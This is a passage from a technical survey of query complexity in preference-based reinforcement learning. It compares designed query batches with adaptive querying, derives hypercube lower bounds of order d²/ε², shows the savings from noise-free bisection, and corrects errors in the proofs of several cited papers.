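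All these comparisons assume that the learner has to run the policies it asks about. That is realistic if, for example, a user receives two answers and picks one. But a learner that knows the dynamics can simulate a bad trajectory and show it to the labeller without running it. It can then query from an optimal design while it runs the policy that currently looks best. The shortfall in round t is about κd/√t, so the total regret is of order κd√T, even though no query depended on an earlier answer.

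### Replacing the search with random weights

The algorithm that keeps every plausible policy is useful for proving what is possible with few answers, but it is not a practical method. When a trajectory's features are not sums over its steps, the algorithm has to search over policies that depend on the whole history. With two states, two actions and five steps, there are 682 possible histories at which to choose an action, and so 2^682 deterministic policies.

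With additive features, planning is easy, and standard methods can check whether a given policy belongs to the kept set by solving a concave maximisation problem. Finding the most uncertain pair of policies in that set is still difficult, because the set need not be convex and the search requires maximising a norm, the same kind of problem that is NP-hard for designed batches.

Randomisation replaces the search with ordinary planning. The low-regret version of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' RPO differs from the version for designed batches only in centring the random weights on the current estimate instead of on zero. These weights, θ̃, have covariance β²V⁻¹, where β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid in the norm of V. The new policy, π̃, is planned for θ̃, and π′ is the previous round's policy.

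This works because the random weights are often optimistic. Let x = φ(π⋆) − φ(π′). The estimate can undervalue the best policy relative to π′ by at most β‖x‖_{V⁻¹}, and the random part of ⟨θ̃, x⟩ has a standard deviation of exactly this size. With probability at least 0.16, the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by one standard deviation, the noise makes up for the undervaluation. Since π̃ is the best policy for θ̃ (ignoring small planning errors), its shortfall is then at most

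⟨θ̃ − θ⋆, φ(π̃) − φ(π′)⟩,

which is an error in the weights multiplied by the difference between the two policies that the learner runs. The rest of the proof extends the bound to rounds without optimism, at the cost of a constant factor, and sums the uncertainties as before. The argument needs π′ to be fixed before the draw, which is one reason to use the previous policy.

Randomisation adds a factor of √d to the regret, because a normal draw in d dimensions typically lands about β√d from its centre, well outside the ellipsoid of radius β. The regret of RPO is of order √(κd³T) up to logarithms, which converts into κd³/ε² queries, as in the batch version. With d = 400, the extra factor is 20 in the regret and 400 in the number of queries. The better dependence on κ comes from the sharper ellipsoid, not from randomisation. With that ellipsoid, the proof for the algorithm that keeps every plausible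 policy would give regret of about √κ·d√T for fixed L and B.

### Asking only when the answer is uncertain

Both algorithms above make a query in every round, even after they have found the best policy. Runzhe Wu and Wen Sun avoid these unnecessary queries in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*. Their learner also plans with randomly perturbed weights and compares the new policy with the previous one. After seeing the two trajectories, it queries them only if the expected disagreement about their reward difference, E|⟨θ − θ′, x⟩|, exceeds a threshold η. The expectation is over two sets of weights, θ and θ′, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance σ²V⁻¹, where V now includes only the pairs already queried.

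The learner can estimate this expectation by sampling, but for linear rewards it is exactly 2σ‖x‖_{V⁻¹}/√π, where π is the number, not a policy. The learner therefore asks when ‖x‖_{V⁻¹} exceeds η√π/(2σ). By the determinant argument from the earlier proof, the values of ‖x‖²_{V⁻¹} for all queried pairs sum to at most about d, up to a logarithmic factor, and each is at least of order η²/σ². Since σ² is of order (κ + B²)d, the learner asks at most about (κ + B²)d²/η² questions. Wu and Sun's theorem has the larger factor (κ + B²)²d⁴ in place of (κ + B²)d², and they say its dependence on d may be loose.

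Skipping a question adds little regret, because the learner skips only pairs whose reward difference it has already estimated fairly well. The error in each skipped round is at most of order η√d, so skipping adds at most about ηT√d to the regret. If the dynamics are known, the rest of the regret is of order √(κ + B²)·d^(3/2)√T, because the other terms in the theorem come from learning the transitions.

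A smaller threshold therefore means less regret and more queries. If η = T^(−s) with s between 0 and 1/2, the regret grows as T^(1−s) and the number of queries as T^(2s). The table gives both for a million rounds, ignoring every factor except T.

| Threshold η | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| T^(−1/4) ≈ 0.03 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| T^(−1/3) = 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| T^(−1/2) = 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

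The next section covers a lower bound showing that no algorithm has better exponents in the worst case. Ignoring other factors, the number of queries in each row is one over the square of the average regret per round. To keep average regret at ε, a learner needs on the order of 1/ε² queries whether it runs for a million rounds or a billion. With the other factors included, the count is about (κ + B²)d³/ε², close to RPO's.

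A learner can achieve the exponents in the first three rows without selective querying. It can make all its queries in one designed batch and then run the policy that looks best, as long as it makes no more than about T^(2/3) queries. Beyond that number, the batch itself causes too much regret, and choosing queries adaptively has an advantage unless the learner can ask about simulated trajectories.

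For rewards that are not linear, Wu and Sun replace the normal distribution with a Bayesian posterior. The learner draws one reward function from the posterior, plans for it, and asks about the resulting pair if two random draws from the posterior disagree enough about the pair's reward difference. The guarantees hold on average over the prior. In place of d they use the eluder dimension D, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which the earlier reward differences never determine the next one. The expected number of queries is at most of order κ²D log N/η², where N is the bracketing number of the class of reward differences. For linear rewards, D and log N are both about d, which gives κ²d²/η². The method also allows rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but planning then becomes hard again.

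Zhao and Jun's objection to optimal designs applies to both versions, because the learner queries a pair whenever its reward difference is uncertain enough, even if the sign of that difference is clear. With η = 0.1, the learner would still query a pair whose difference it estimates at 5 ± 1.

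## Lower bounds that hold for every query strategy

The number of queries guaranteed to be enough to find an ε-optimal policy grows as d²/ε² for both designed batches and adaptive querying. No strategy can improve on this rate in the worst case, because a single answer carries too little information. This limit holds even for a learner that knows the dynamics, can construct any pair of trajectories, has unlimited computing time and can choose each query after seeing all the earlier answers.

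### What one answer can reveal

Suppose that a query has reward difference a under one candidate reward and b under another. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well the answer tells the two candidates apart. It is the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio when the first candidate is true. If A(z) = log(1 + e^z), whose derivative is σ, the divergence equals

A(b) − A(a) − σ(a)(b − a).

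The divergence is the gap at b between A and its tangent at a. The second derivative of A is the slope of the logistic function, which never exceeds 1/4, so the divergence is at most (a − b)²/8.

If the candidates are 0.1 and −0.1, for example, one answer contributes about 0.005. After 200 answers the total is 1, and the learner would still pick the wrong candidate about a quarter of the time.

This limit also holds when the learner chooses queries adaptively. The probability of a record of queries and answers is a product of factors for the learner's choices and factors for the labeller's answers. The learner's choices depend on earlier answers but not directly on the true reward, so their factors cancel in the likelihood ratio between two candidate rewards. The divergence between the record's distributions under those rewards is therefore the expected sum of the divergences of the individual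 answers.

### Many unknown signs

Let each of the d weights be Δ or −Δ, so that the possible weight vectors are the corners of a hypercube. Let every trajectory's features have length at most 1, so that difference vectors have length at most 2. Flipping the sign of weight i changes the reward difference of a query x by 2Δxᵢ, so the answer contributes at most Δ²xᵢ²/2 to the divergence for that sign. Summed over all the signs, one query contributes at most

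Δ²‖x‖²/2 ≤ 2Δ².

After n queries, the learner has at most 2nΔ² of information about the d signs in total, or 2nΔ²/d per sign on average. Querying adaptively can change how that information is divided among the signs, but it cannot raise the total above 2nΔ².

By Pinsker's inequality, anyone who guesses which of two equally likely distributions produced some data is wrong with probability at least ½(1 − √(D/2)), where D is the divergence between them. If all corners of the hypercube are equally likely, averaging this over the signs shows that the expected share of wrong signs is at least

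½(1 − √(nΔ²/d)).

A learner with at most d/(4Δ²) answers therefore gets at least a quarter of the signs wrong on average, compared with half for random guessing.

### From wrong signs to bad policies

Suppose the expected features of the available policies fill the unit ball. The best policy's features then point in the direction of θ⋆, and its value is Δ√d. If the learner's policy has the wrong sign in k coordinates, its value is at most Δ√(d − k), so its shortfall is at least kΔ/(2√d). With a quarter of the signs wrong, the average shortfall is at least Δ√d/8. Setting Δ = 8ε/√d makes this equal to ε, and the number of queries becomes

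d/(4Δ²) = d²/(256ε²).

Any learner that makes this many queries or fewer has an expected shortfall of at least ε for some corner of the hypercube.

A simple decision process is just as hard. The running example extends to d steps, with a binary choice and a separate weight at each step. One query can test the signs of all d weights at once, but it gives at most Δ²/2 of information about each sign. At least a quarter of the choices are therefore wrong on average until n exceeds 1/Δ². Each wrong choice lowers the policy's value by Δ, so setting Δ = 4ε/d gives a lower bound of d²/(16ε²).

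For 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,500 queries. A designed batch can come close to this if each query compares an action sequence with its exact opposite and the difference vectors are orthogonal. By the normal approximation, about 4,600 such queries keep the expected shortfall below 0.1, provided that the weights are small enough for every answer to be nearly a coin toss. For such weights, adaptive querying cannot halve this number.

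Scheid and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for choosing responses to prompts. For d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d², and for any algorithm that queries n pairs, there are responses and weights in the unit ball for which the expected shortfall on the worst prompt is at least

d e^(−5) / (4√n).

The algorithm therefore needs at least about d²/(352,000ε²) queries to reach ε. The hard case is again a hypercube, with weights ±√(d/n). The printed proof assumes that reward differences stay below 1/2, but they can reach 2 when n = d². The bound (a − b)²/8 has no such restriction, and using it repairs the proof and improves e^(−5) to e^(−2).

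The theorem also covers adaptive learners, so ODPO, the batch algorithm of Scheid and colleagues, has the best possible dependence on d and n up to logarithms. But the upper bound on the shortfall is about 18,000 times the lower bound, ignoring logarithmic factors, which corresponds to a factor of more than 300 million in the number of queries.

### The lower bound for regret

The hypercube also gives a lower bound on regret. The learner gets at most T answers in T rounds. If the policies' features fill the unit ball and Δ = ½√(d/T), every policy the learner runs has an average shortfall of at least Δ√d/8. Its expected regret is therefore at least d√T/16 for some corner of the hypercube.

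Lower bounds that hold for every query strategy usually come from linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a feature vector and receives a noisy numerical reward. Pacchiano and colleagues call their regret bound nearly optimal because linear bandits have a lower bound of order d√T, and they credit the link between linear bandits and their own problem to a 2021 paper by Saha. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) gives a reduction of this kind. Its setting has no states, and in each round the learner receives K options and picks two to compare.

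The reduction turns any preference learner into a bandit learner. When the preference learner proposes a pair, the bandit learner plays both options in turn and reports which one earned the larger reward. If the reward noise is Gumbel, the difference between two independent noise terms is logistic, so the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. T queries take 2T bandit rounds, and the bandit regret is twice the preference regret, so a preference learner's regret over T queries is at least half the smallest regret possible in 2T bandit rounds.

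The resulting rate depends on which bandit bound is used in the reduction. Saha and Gopalan use a bound for lists of K options and obtain √(dT). Getting d√T requires a bound for a much richer set of options, such as the unit ball. That bound must hold for Gumbel noise, which is not a serious obstacle because shifting a Gumbel distribution by a small amount z gives a divergence of about z²/2, the same as for a standard normal distribution.

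Saha and Gopalan also give two algorithms, with regret of order d√T and √(dT log K), where K is the number of options. They describe the first as a factor of √d from optimal, which is right when K is small. In their simulations with 80 options, the first algorithm fell behind the second as d grew. But with 2^d options, both rates are of order d√T.

The hypercube argument limits how quickly a learner can find a good policy, because it directly bounds the shortfall of the final policy. A lower bound on regret alone would not establish this limit, since a learner judged only by its final policy need not avoid bad trajectories.

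### Why papers quote both d/ε² and d²/ε²

The hypercube bound applies when one policy has to get many choices right at once. Choosing the best of d separate options, each with its own weight, is easier. Suppose all options have reward 0 except one, which has reward Δ. Each query gives information only about the two options it compares, so with n queries, each option appears in 2n/d of them on average. If d is at least 4 and n is at most d/(2Δ²), the learner misses the best option at least half the time on average. With Δ = 2ε, this gives a lower bound of d/(8ε²) queries.

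The upper bounds make the same distinction. For a finite set Π of policies, the factor d in the count for a designed batch is the largest possible value of q², the squared distance between two policies' expected features in the design's norm. Keeping q² instead gives

n ≥ 8κq² log(2|Π|/δ) / ε².

The table compares three problems. The upper bounds leave out constants, κ and the dependence on δ.

| Problem | q² | Logarithm of the number of policies | Upper bound | Lower bound |
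|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of d separate options | d − 1 | log d | d log d/ε² | d/(8ε²) |
| Make one binary choice in each of d equally likely situations | 1 | 0.69d | d/ε² | d/(16ε²) |
| Make d binary choices in a row | d | 0.69d | d²/ε² | d²/(16ε²) |

The last two problems have the same number of policies and the same number of weights. In the situations problem, an episode contains only one of the d choices, so a wrong choice has little effect on the average reward. When the choices come in a row, every episode contains all of them, and the losses from wrong choices add up.

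The power of d can also depend on how the error in the weights is measured. Under the maximum-likelihood bound, about κ²d/ε² queries reduce the error to ε if distance is defined by Σ, the average outer product of the queries' feature differences. Reaching the same error in Euclidean distance takes more queries. If features have length at most 1, the trace of Σ is at most 4, so the trace of Σ⁻¹ is at least d²/4. By the lower bound of Li and Xu, the expected squared error is then at least of order d²/n, so the learner needs on the order of d²/ε² queries.

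With fixed data, the coverage coefficient C may add a factor of d to the query count. For linear rewards, FREEHAND's count of C²κ² log N/ε² scales as d/ε² if C is treated as a constant, but in the worst case C² is of order d even for the best possible design.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) omits this factor of d from its query bound. Its algorithm, Sim-OPRL, learns a model of the environment from unlabelled trajectories and asks for preferences between pairs of trajectories simulated in that model. The paper derives a preference query complexity of order κ²d/ε² and states that this matches earlier results for known environments, citing Pacchiano and colleagues and *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). But both cited papers prove regret bounds that grow as d√T, which convert into d²/ε² queries.

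The rate also contradicts the hypercube bound. If the learned model is exact, Sim-OPRL is an adaptive learner with known dynamics, and no such learner can succeed with d/ε² queries on every linear problem. The error is in how Pace and colleagues bound the uncertainty of the queried pairs. They show that each reward in the confidence set has a small average error over these pairs, then use nearly the same bound for the average of the largest error that any reward in the set makes on each pair. Different rewards can have the largest error on different pairs, so the second average can be much greater. For linear rewards, the largest squared error on a pair x is proportional to xᵀΣ⁻¹x, whose average over the queries is exactly d. Restoring this factor gives κ²d²/ε², which agrees with the earlier papers. The correction does not affect the experiments, where Sim-OPRL needed fewer queries than methods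 that sampled pairs from the existing data.

### Factors that remain unmatched

For general linear features, the upper and lower bounds match on d²/ε² for the number of queries and on d√T for regret, but not on κ. In the hypercube examples, all reward differences are of order ε, so every answer is close to a coin toss and κ is close to its minimum of 4. The lower bounds therefore do not show that the factor κ in the upper bounds is necessary. Predictable answers can even reduce regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) cites a regret bound by Di and colleagues of order d√(Σₜ σₜ²) for problems without states, where σₜ² is the variance of the answer in round t. In the hypercube examples each variance is about 1/4, so this bound is still of order d√T, but it is smaller when the answers are more predictable.

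The upper bounds also contain logarithms of n or T that the lower bounds lack. In the problem of d separate options, the lower bound lacks the upper bound's log d factor too.

The horizon is less of a problem than it may seem. Chen and colleagues list a gap of √H between their upper and lower regret bounds as an open question. Their upper bound has one term for learning the transitions and another for learning the preferences, and only the first contains √H. When the dynamics are known, the preference term remains, and it matches their lower bound up to logarithms. (They scale the problem so that regret measures probabilities of winning a comparison, which hides any growth of the total reward with H.)

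A short horizon can reduce the number of queries needed below d²/ε², because a trajectory of H steps includes at most H choices. Suppose d states form separate chains of H states each, every state has a binary choice and its own weight, and the agent starts in a random chain. If each query compares two trajectories from the same chain, it gives information about only H of the d signs, and the hypercube argument yields a lower bound of dH/(16ε²). The finite-policy formula has q² = H here, so the upper bound is also of order dH/ε², apart from κ and the confidence term. With 100 states and 20 steps, dH is 2,000, while d² is 10,000. These bounds do not establish whether a similar reduction is possible in every environment with a short horizon and a separate weight for each state and action.

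## When adaptive choice needs far fewer queries

The lower bounds that hold for every query strategy rely on the labeller's answers being nearly random. They no longer apply if the labeller always picks the trajectory with more reward. In that case, an adaptive learner can need exponentially fewer queries than one that fixes its queries in advance.

### Bisection

A noise-free answer gives the sign of ⟨θ⋆, x⟩, which shows on which side of the hyperplane ⟨θ, x⟩ = 0 the weight vector θ⋆ lies. A good query splits the remaining candidates into two parts of similar size, so either answer removes about half of them.

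Noise-free answers don't depend on the scale of the reward, so we can set θ₁ = 1 in the running example. We can then learn only that θ₂ lies between 0 and 1 from the six possible queries.

Now suppose the agent faces both choices 1,000 times in an episode, and each feature is the share of times it takes action 1. Comparing a trajectory with features (0, 1) with one that has features (0.5, 0) tests whether θ₂ is greater than 0.5. If the true value is 0.4, the answer is no. The learner next tries 0.25 and then 0.375, and both times the answer is yes. Each answer halves the interval, so ten answers narrow it to about 0.001.

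A learner that draws its thresholds at random knows only that θ₂ lies between the nearest threshold below it and the nearest one above. After n queries, the gap between those two averages about 2/n, so narrowing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 queries. Most of these queries add no information because the learner could already predict their answers. Once it has narrowed θ₂ to an interval of width 0.01, only one random threshold in a hundred falls inside that interval.

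Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, prove that the same saving is possible with d weights. Let ε be the share of random pairs that the estimated weights put in the wrong order. A learner that asks about random pairs needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε answers, and an adaptive learner needs only about

(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε).

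In each round, the adaptive learner asks only about pairs whose estimated reward difference is below a threshold, then refits the weights and lowers the threshold. Skipping the other pairs loses little information because, when two weight vectors are separated by a small angle α, nearly all the pairs they rank differently have a reward difference of at most a multiple of α. Each round takes on the order of d answers, apart from the confidence terms, and reduces the angle between the estimated and true weights by a constant factor.

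In the last round, only a fraction of order ε of the pairs lie close enough to the boundary to be worth querying, so the learner has to search through many pairs to find them. A learner that knows the dynamics can simulate the candidate pairs.

The result also requires the difference vectors to follow a log-concave distribution, one whose density has a concave logarithm, such as a normal distribution or a uniform distribution over a convex set. In a real decision process, their distribution may be far from log-concave. The original running example has only four difference vectors, and in the earlier example of a safe and a risky action, no noise-free query could show which action was better on average.

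### Why a batch cannot imitate bisection

A designed batch of queries achieves the same worst-case rate as adaptive querying when answers are noisy, but not when they are noise-free. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies a labeller who prefers whichever of two items is closer to an unknown ideal point, so each answer places this point on one side of a hyperplane. Linear rewards lead to the same geometry. If we set the first weight to 1, each answer places the other k = d − 1 weights on one side of a hyperplane in k dimensions.

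If the point lies in a ball of radius R, about kR/ε random comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, provably locate it to within ε. No fixed set of comparisons can do much better, because with fewer than (2/e)kR/ε comparisons, some two points at least ε apart produce identical answers.

The proof uses the fact that a batch of m hyperplanes cuts k-dimensional space into at most about (em/k)^k cells. At least one cell has at least the average volume, so its diameter is at least that of a ball with that volume. For fixed k, the number of cells grows only as m^k, whereas m adaptive answers can distinguish 2^m cases, because each new hyperplane only has to cut the one cell consistent with the earlier answers.

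For d = 400, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, any batch needs at least about 294,000 queries. An adaptive learner that can construct any difference vector needs about 6,400, even if it simply bisects the range of each weight in turn.

### Ranking items that have few features

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) applies this idea to ranking n items completely. Each item has a known position in d-dimensional space, and the labeller again prefers the item closer to an unknown point. Linear rewards are a special case. Without the positions, 100 items have 100! possible rankings, or about 2^525, so a learner needs at least 525 one-bit answers to be sure of the right one. Knowing the positions reduces the number of possible rankings to about n^(2d)/(2^d d!), which is about 2^100 for 100 items in ten dimensions.

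The learner takes the items in random order and inserts each one into the ranking so far. It asks about a pair only if the earlier answers and the known positions do not already imply the result. Once k items are in place, the chance that it must ask to compare the next item with any given one of them is at most of order d/k². The next item needs about d/k queries on average, and adding these up over all items gives a total of order d log n.

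In simulations with 100 items, the learner never used more than twice the minimum number of queries. In ten dimensions, that is at most about 200 queries, whereas a random set must contain at least about 4,600 of the 4,950 possible pairs to have an even chance of determining the ranking.

The d log n bound is an average over equally likely rankings. In the worst case, the learner can need n − 1 queries even when positions are two-dimensional. This happens when the true ranking has n − 1 neighbours, each of which differs from it in a single comparison. Only that comparison can rule out the neighbour, so the learner has to make all n − 1 comparisons.

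### Recovering a whole table of rewards

Drago and colleagues prove that a learner choosing all its queries in advance needs at least HSA(SA − 1)/2 of them, in the worst case, to recover a reward that reproduces all of the labeller's noise-free preferences. For an adaptive learner, the lower bound is of order HSA log₂(SA).

Both bounds come from sorting. At each step, the learner has to find at least the order of the SA rewards. It can compare two of them directly by swapping a single state-action pair in a trajectory. A batch has to include every pair of rewards, because any two could be neighbours in the true order, and no chain of other comparisons would then reveal which is higher. An adaptive learner can use transitivity to skip pairs, since it doesn't need to compare a with c once it knows that a beats b and b beats c.

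With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are 40 rewards and therefore 780 pairs at each step, so the batch needs 3,900 queries. The 40 rewards have 40! possible orders, and log₂(40!) is about 159, so an adaptive learner needs at least 160 queries per step, or 800 in total. A learner can come close to this by inserting the rewards one at a time and finding each one's place by bisection, which takes at most 177 queries per step, or 885 in total.

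Sorting each step is necessary but not always sufficient. In the running example, sorting shows that action 1 is better at both steps, but not whether the labeller prefers (1,0) or (0,1). That depends on which step has the larger difference, and finding out takes further queries.

Omitting a single query can leave a large error in the learned reward. Suppose the learner has asked every necessary query except one, which compares two rewards that are neighbours in the true order. Both orders of that pair are still possible, and noise-free answers give no information about the size of a difference. The remaining candidates therefore include a reward function that puts the worse of the two near the maximum R_max and the better one near 0.

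One omission can cause the largest error that Drago and colleagues' measure allows, but that error is at most R_max/2, not R_max as they conclude. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, which matches each candidate with the nearest reward function that has the correct preferences. Squeezing a correct reward function towards the middle of the range leaves all its preferences unchanged, so the distance cannot exceed R_max/2.

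Finding a good policy takes less. Drago and colleagues explain that a reward used only for this purpose has to be accurate only where the optimal policy goes. The learner also has to check that the alternatives are worse, but it does not have to rank them against each other. If transitions are deterministic, it can do this by working backwards:

1. At the last step, find the best action in each state by comparing trajectories that are identical up to that point. This takes A − 1 queries per state.
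2. Move back one step. In each state, compare A trajectories, each of which takes a different action and then continues in the way already found to be best.
3. Repeat until the first step.

The method needs at most SH(A − 1) queries, or 150 in the example, while learning the whole table takes at least 800. It uses only possible trajectories, but it must be adaptive because the trajectories it compares at each step depend on the answers about later steps.

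### A rare context that random sampling misses

Claims for active querying need more care when answers are noisy. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) considers N contexts, such as prompts to a language model, with two possible actions in each. It shows that a learner that picks contexts uniformly at random can have a constant shortfall.

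In this construction, the difference vector between the better and the worse action is (1, 0) in every context except a rare one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). The true weights are α(1/2, √3/2), so the better action's reward is higher by α/2 in every context. With α = 2 log(N − 1), each answer is correct with probability 1 − 1/N. If the learner asks T questions, then with probability at least 1 − 2T/N it never sees the rare context and receives only correct answers. The maximum-likelihood estimate with length at most α is then (α, 0). In the rare context, this estimate puts the better action's reward α/2 below the worse action's, so the learner picks the worse action and loses α/2 in true reward.

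With 1,000 contexts and 50 queries, this happens at least 90% of the time, and the loss in the rare context is 6.9. The result relies on two features of the set-up:

- **There are far fewer queries than contexts.** Das and colleagues assume this explicitly. One correct answer about the rare context is enough to repair the estimate, and after 3,000 random queries the chance of having missed that context is only 5%.
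- **The loss is that of the worst context.** If all contexts are equally likely, the average loss is 6.9/1,000, or about 0.007. A learner that wants an ε-optimal policy with ε = 0.01 has already succeeded.

The growing reward scale matters less. It makes all the answers agree, so the estimate is easy to calculate. With a fixed scale, the answers from the common contexts still leave the second weight undetermined, and a learner that penalises long weight vectors sets it to zero and makes the same mistake.

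The construction also doesn't show that a learner has to adapt, because a designed batch solves the problem if the learner knows all the contexts beforehand, as in the earlier examples with one unusual prompt or pair. Two queries are enough, one about a common context and one about the rare context. For N = 1,000, both answers are correct with probability 0.998, in which case the constrained estimate equals the true weights.

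The algorithm that Das and colleagues propose, APO, chooses both the context and the pair of actions. In each round it fits the weights and estimates the Fisher information H from them. It then asks about the difference vector x with the largest ‖x‖_{H⁻¹}, and at the end it acts on the average of its estimates. If the weights have length at most B, the shortfall in the worst context is at most of order

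B^(3/2) d √(κ/T),

up to logarithms. About κB³d²/ε² queries are therefore enough, which is the same dependence on d and ε as for a designed batch. In the construction with the rare context, κ is greater than N, so the guarantee is empty until T exceeds N. APO itself does well there, since it asks about both kinds of context in its first two rounds.

Das and colleagues trained a reward model on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier instead of a human labeller. APO's reward model was more accurate with 5% of the available comparisons than a model trained on a random 40%. However, the version they tested replaces H with the information matrix V, which does not depend on the answers. The learner could have chosen the same queries in advance, so the experiment is evidence for careful selection rather than for adaptive querying.

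### Which savings survive noise

Under the Bradley–Terry model, bisection needs many more answers per comparison as it nears its target. In the example with 1,000 repeated choices, suppose the learner must decide whether θ₂ is above or below a threshold 0.001 away. The reward difference is 0.001, so the labeller answers correctly with probability 0.50025. Settling this one comparison at 95% confidence takes about 15 million answers, whereas the whole noise-free search took ten.

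If the features are counts instead of shares, all rewards are 1,000 times as large, and a threshold 0.001 away from θ₂ produces a reward difference of 1. About 20 answers settle that comparison, and thresholds further away need fewer. An adaptive learner that knows the first weight can find θ₂ to within 0.001 with roughly 100 answers. A batch spread evenly over all the thresholds would need about 3,800, because almost all its answers would be predictable.

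Adaptive search therefore has an exponential advantage only until the learner finds the region where answers become uncertain. This is consistent with the lower bound of order d²/ε², which requires few queries when ε is about 1, however large the range of rewards. Even with adaptive choice, reducing the error from 1 to 0.1 takes about 100 times as many answers in the uncertain region.

Zhou, Price and Nguyen (2025), in *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression*, give a formal example of the same kind. N points lie in a row, and point i gets a positive answer with probability σ(a(i − t)), where the slope a is between 1 and 2 and the location t is unknown. The goal is to predict these probabilities with a root-mean-square error of 1/(20√N) over all points. Bisection with repeated queries needs on the order of log N · log log N answers, while random sampling needs on the order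 of N, because only a few points near t are informative. They also give an algorithm for general logistic regression that uses at most a polynomial in the smallest number of queries that could solve the given problem, times d² and logarithmic factors.

Adaptive choice still gives exponential savings when each answer is correct with a probability that stays clearly above 1/2. Balcan and Long extend their analysis to this case. Jamieson and Nowak repeat each query and take a majority vote. If the error rate is at most p, their method needs about d(1 − 2p)^(−2) log²(n/δ) queries on average.

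Bradley–Terry answers don't fit this assumption well, because the error rate p approaches 1/2 for pairs with similar rewards. If 100 items have rewards within a range of 10, at least one neighbouring pair differs by at most about 0.1. For that pair, 1 − 2p is about 0.05, and the factor (1 − 2p)^(−2) is about 400. Adding more items to the same range brings the closest pair closer together, and the factor grows at least as fast as n², which outweighs the saving from log n.

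Majority voting also needs independent answers, but a person asked the same question twice may repeat a mistake. Jamieson and Nowak therefore give a second version that compares the two items indirectly, through other items that may lie between them. They tested it on human judgements of how similar 100 audio signals were, with the signals placed in two dimensions. The learner requested 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human answers, compared with 23% for the rankings implied by the signals' positions.

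*On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (2018) analyses a logistic regression learner that asks about the cases it is least sure of. Once there are many answers, a variant of this method reduces the number of labels needed, compared with random sampling, by a factor close to one over the error rate of the best possible classifier, up to a constant. If the best weights predict 99% of a labeller's answers, the learner could need about a hundred times fewer queries. In the running example, even the true weights mispredict 32% of answers to random queries, which suggests a factor of about three. The paper also lists earlier experiments on uncertainty sampling, whose results ranged from a fivefold reduction in labels to worse performance than random sampling.

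## Which pairs to ask about when some are easy to order

The lower bound of order d²/ε² comes from problems whose weights shrink along with ε, so that the options in every choice stay close in value. In any one problem, however, the weights are fixed. Once ε is smaller than the gap between the best and second-best policies, a learner that must return a deterministic policy can succeed only by returning the best one, and reducing ε further doesn't change the task. In the running example, the best trajectory earns 1.4 and the runner-up 1.0, so this holds for every ε below 0.4. Bounds that use properties of the particular problem, such as this gap, are called instance-dependent.

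The algorithm that keeps every policy that might be best already has a bound that depends on the gap g between the best and second-best policies. Once it can guarantee that every policy it keeps falls short of the best by less than g, only the best policy is left. This takes on the order of κ²d²/g² queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, however small ε is.

The gap between whole policies can be tiny. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely situations, a wrong choice in the last situation makes a policy worse by only 0.0009 on average, so 1/g² exceeds a million. Within that situation, the gap is 0.09.

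The reward gap that matters also depends on the goal. Suppose the weights in the running example were (1, 0.95). About 40 direct answers would determine both signs, and therefore the best policy. A learner that also had to order (1,0) and (0,1), whose rewards differ by 0.05, would need about 6,100 more answers.

### Asking only when the best action is in doubt

Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, measure the gap within each situation. Their learner, AURORA, meets T situations in turn, which an adversary may choose, and has A actions in each. In every round it does the following:

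1. Keep every preference function whose predictions on the pairs already queried are close to those of a regression method that updates after each answer.
2. List the actions that are best in the current situation under at least one of these functions.
3. If the list has one action, take it and ask nothing. Otherwise draw two actions from the list and ask which is better.

At first the learner draws all listed actions with equal probability. When the estimated regret reaches about √T, it starts to favour actions that look good. Unlike Wu and Sun's rule, this one ignores uncertainty that could not change the choice of action.

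Let g now be the smallest amount by which the best action beats any other in any situation. Up to logarithms, the number of queries is at most of order

min(T, A³β³D²/g²),

where D is the eluder dimension and β measures the size of the class of preference functions. The learner does not need to know g. The argument starts from a function that the learner has kept and that ranks a wrong action first. The function puts that action level with or above the truly best one, whereas the true difference is at least g in the other direction. The kept functions therefore disagree by at least g about this pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often that can happen as answers accumulate.

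Sekhari and colleagues summarise the bound as D²/g², but this leaves out other large factors. For linear rewards, β and D are both of order d, so the full count is A³d⁵/g². With two actions, ten weights and a gap of 0.1, this is fewer queries than asking in every round only if T exceeds 80 million, even ignoring constant factors. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on D can be improved. Learners with low regret cannot improve the dependence on g, because any learner whose expected regret is always at most of order √(AT) makes on the order of A/g² queries in some problem with g = √(A/T). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* uses the same kind of gap for linear rewards.

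If some situations have smaller gaps, the bound gains a term of order T_ε²β/A, where T_ε is the number of rounds in which the gap is at most ε and A is the number of actions. This term is large because T_ε is squared. If the gap is at most ε in 1% of a million rounds and there are two actions, the term exceeds a million, and the guarantee is no better than asking in every round.

For tasks with H steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of the method per step, which multiplies the bound by H. The labeller compares two actions in a state by the reward that would follow if an expert's policy chose every later action. The learner can outperform the expert by finding better actions, but it still judges each action by what the expert would do next. Suppose action 1 earns 0.1 less than action 0 at the first step but makes a reward of 1 available at the second, which the expert never collects.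 The labeller's answers then favour action 0 at the first step, and the learner misses the best policy.

### Dividing uncertainty by the margin

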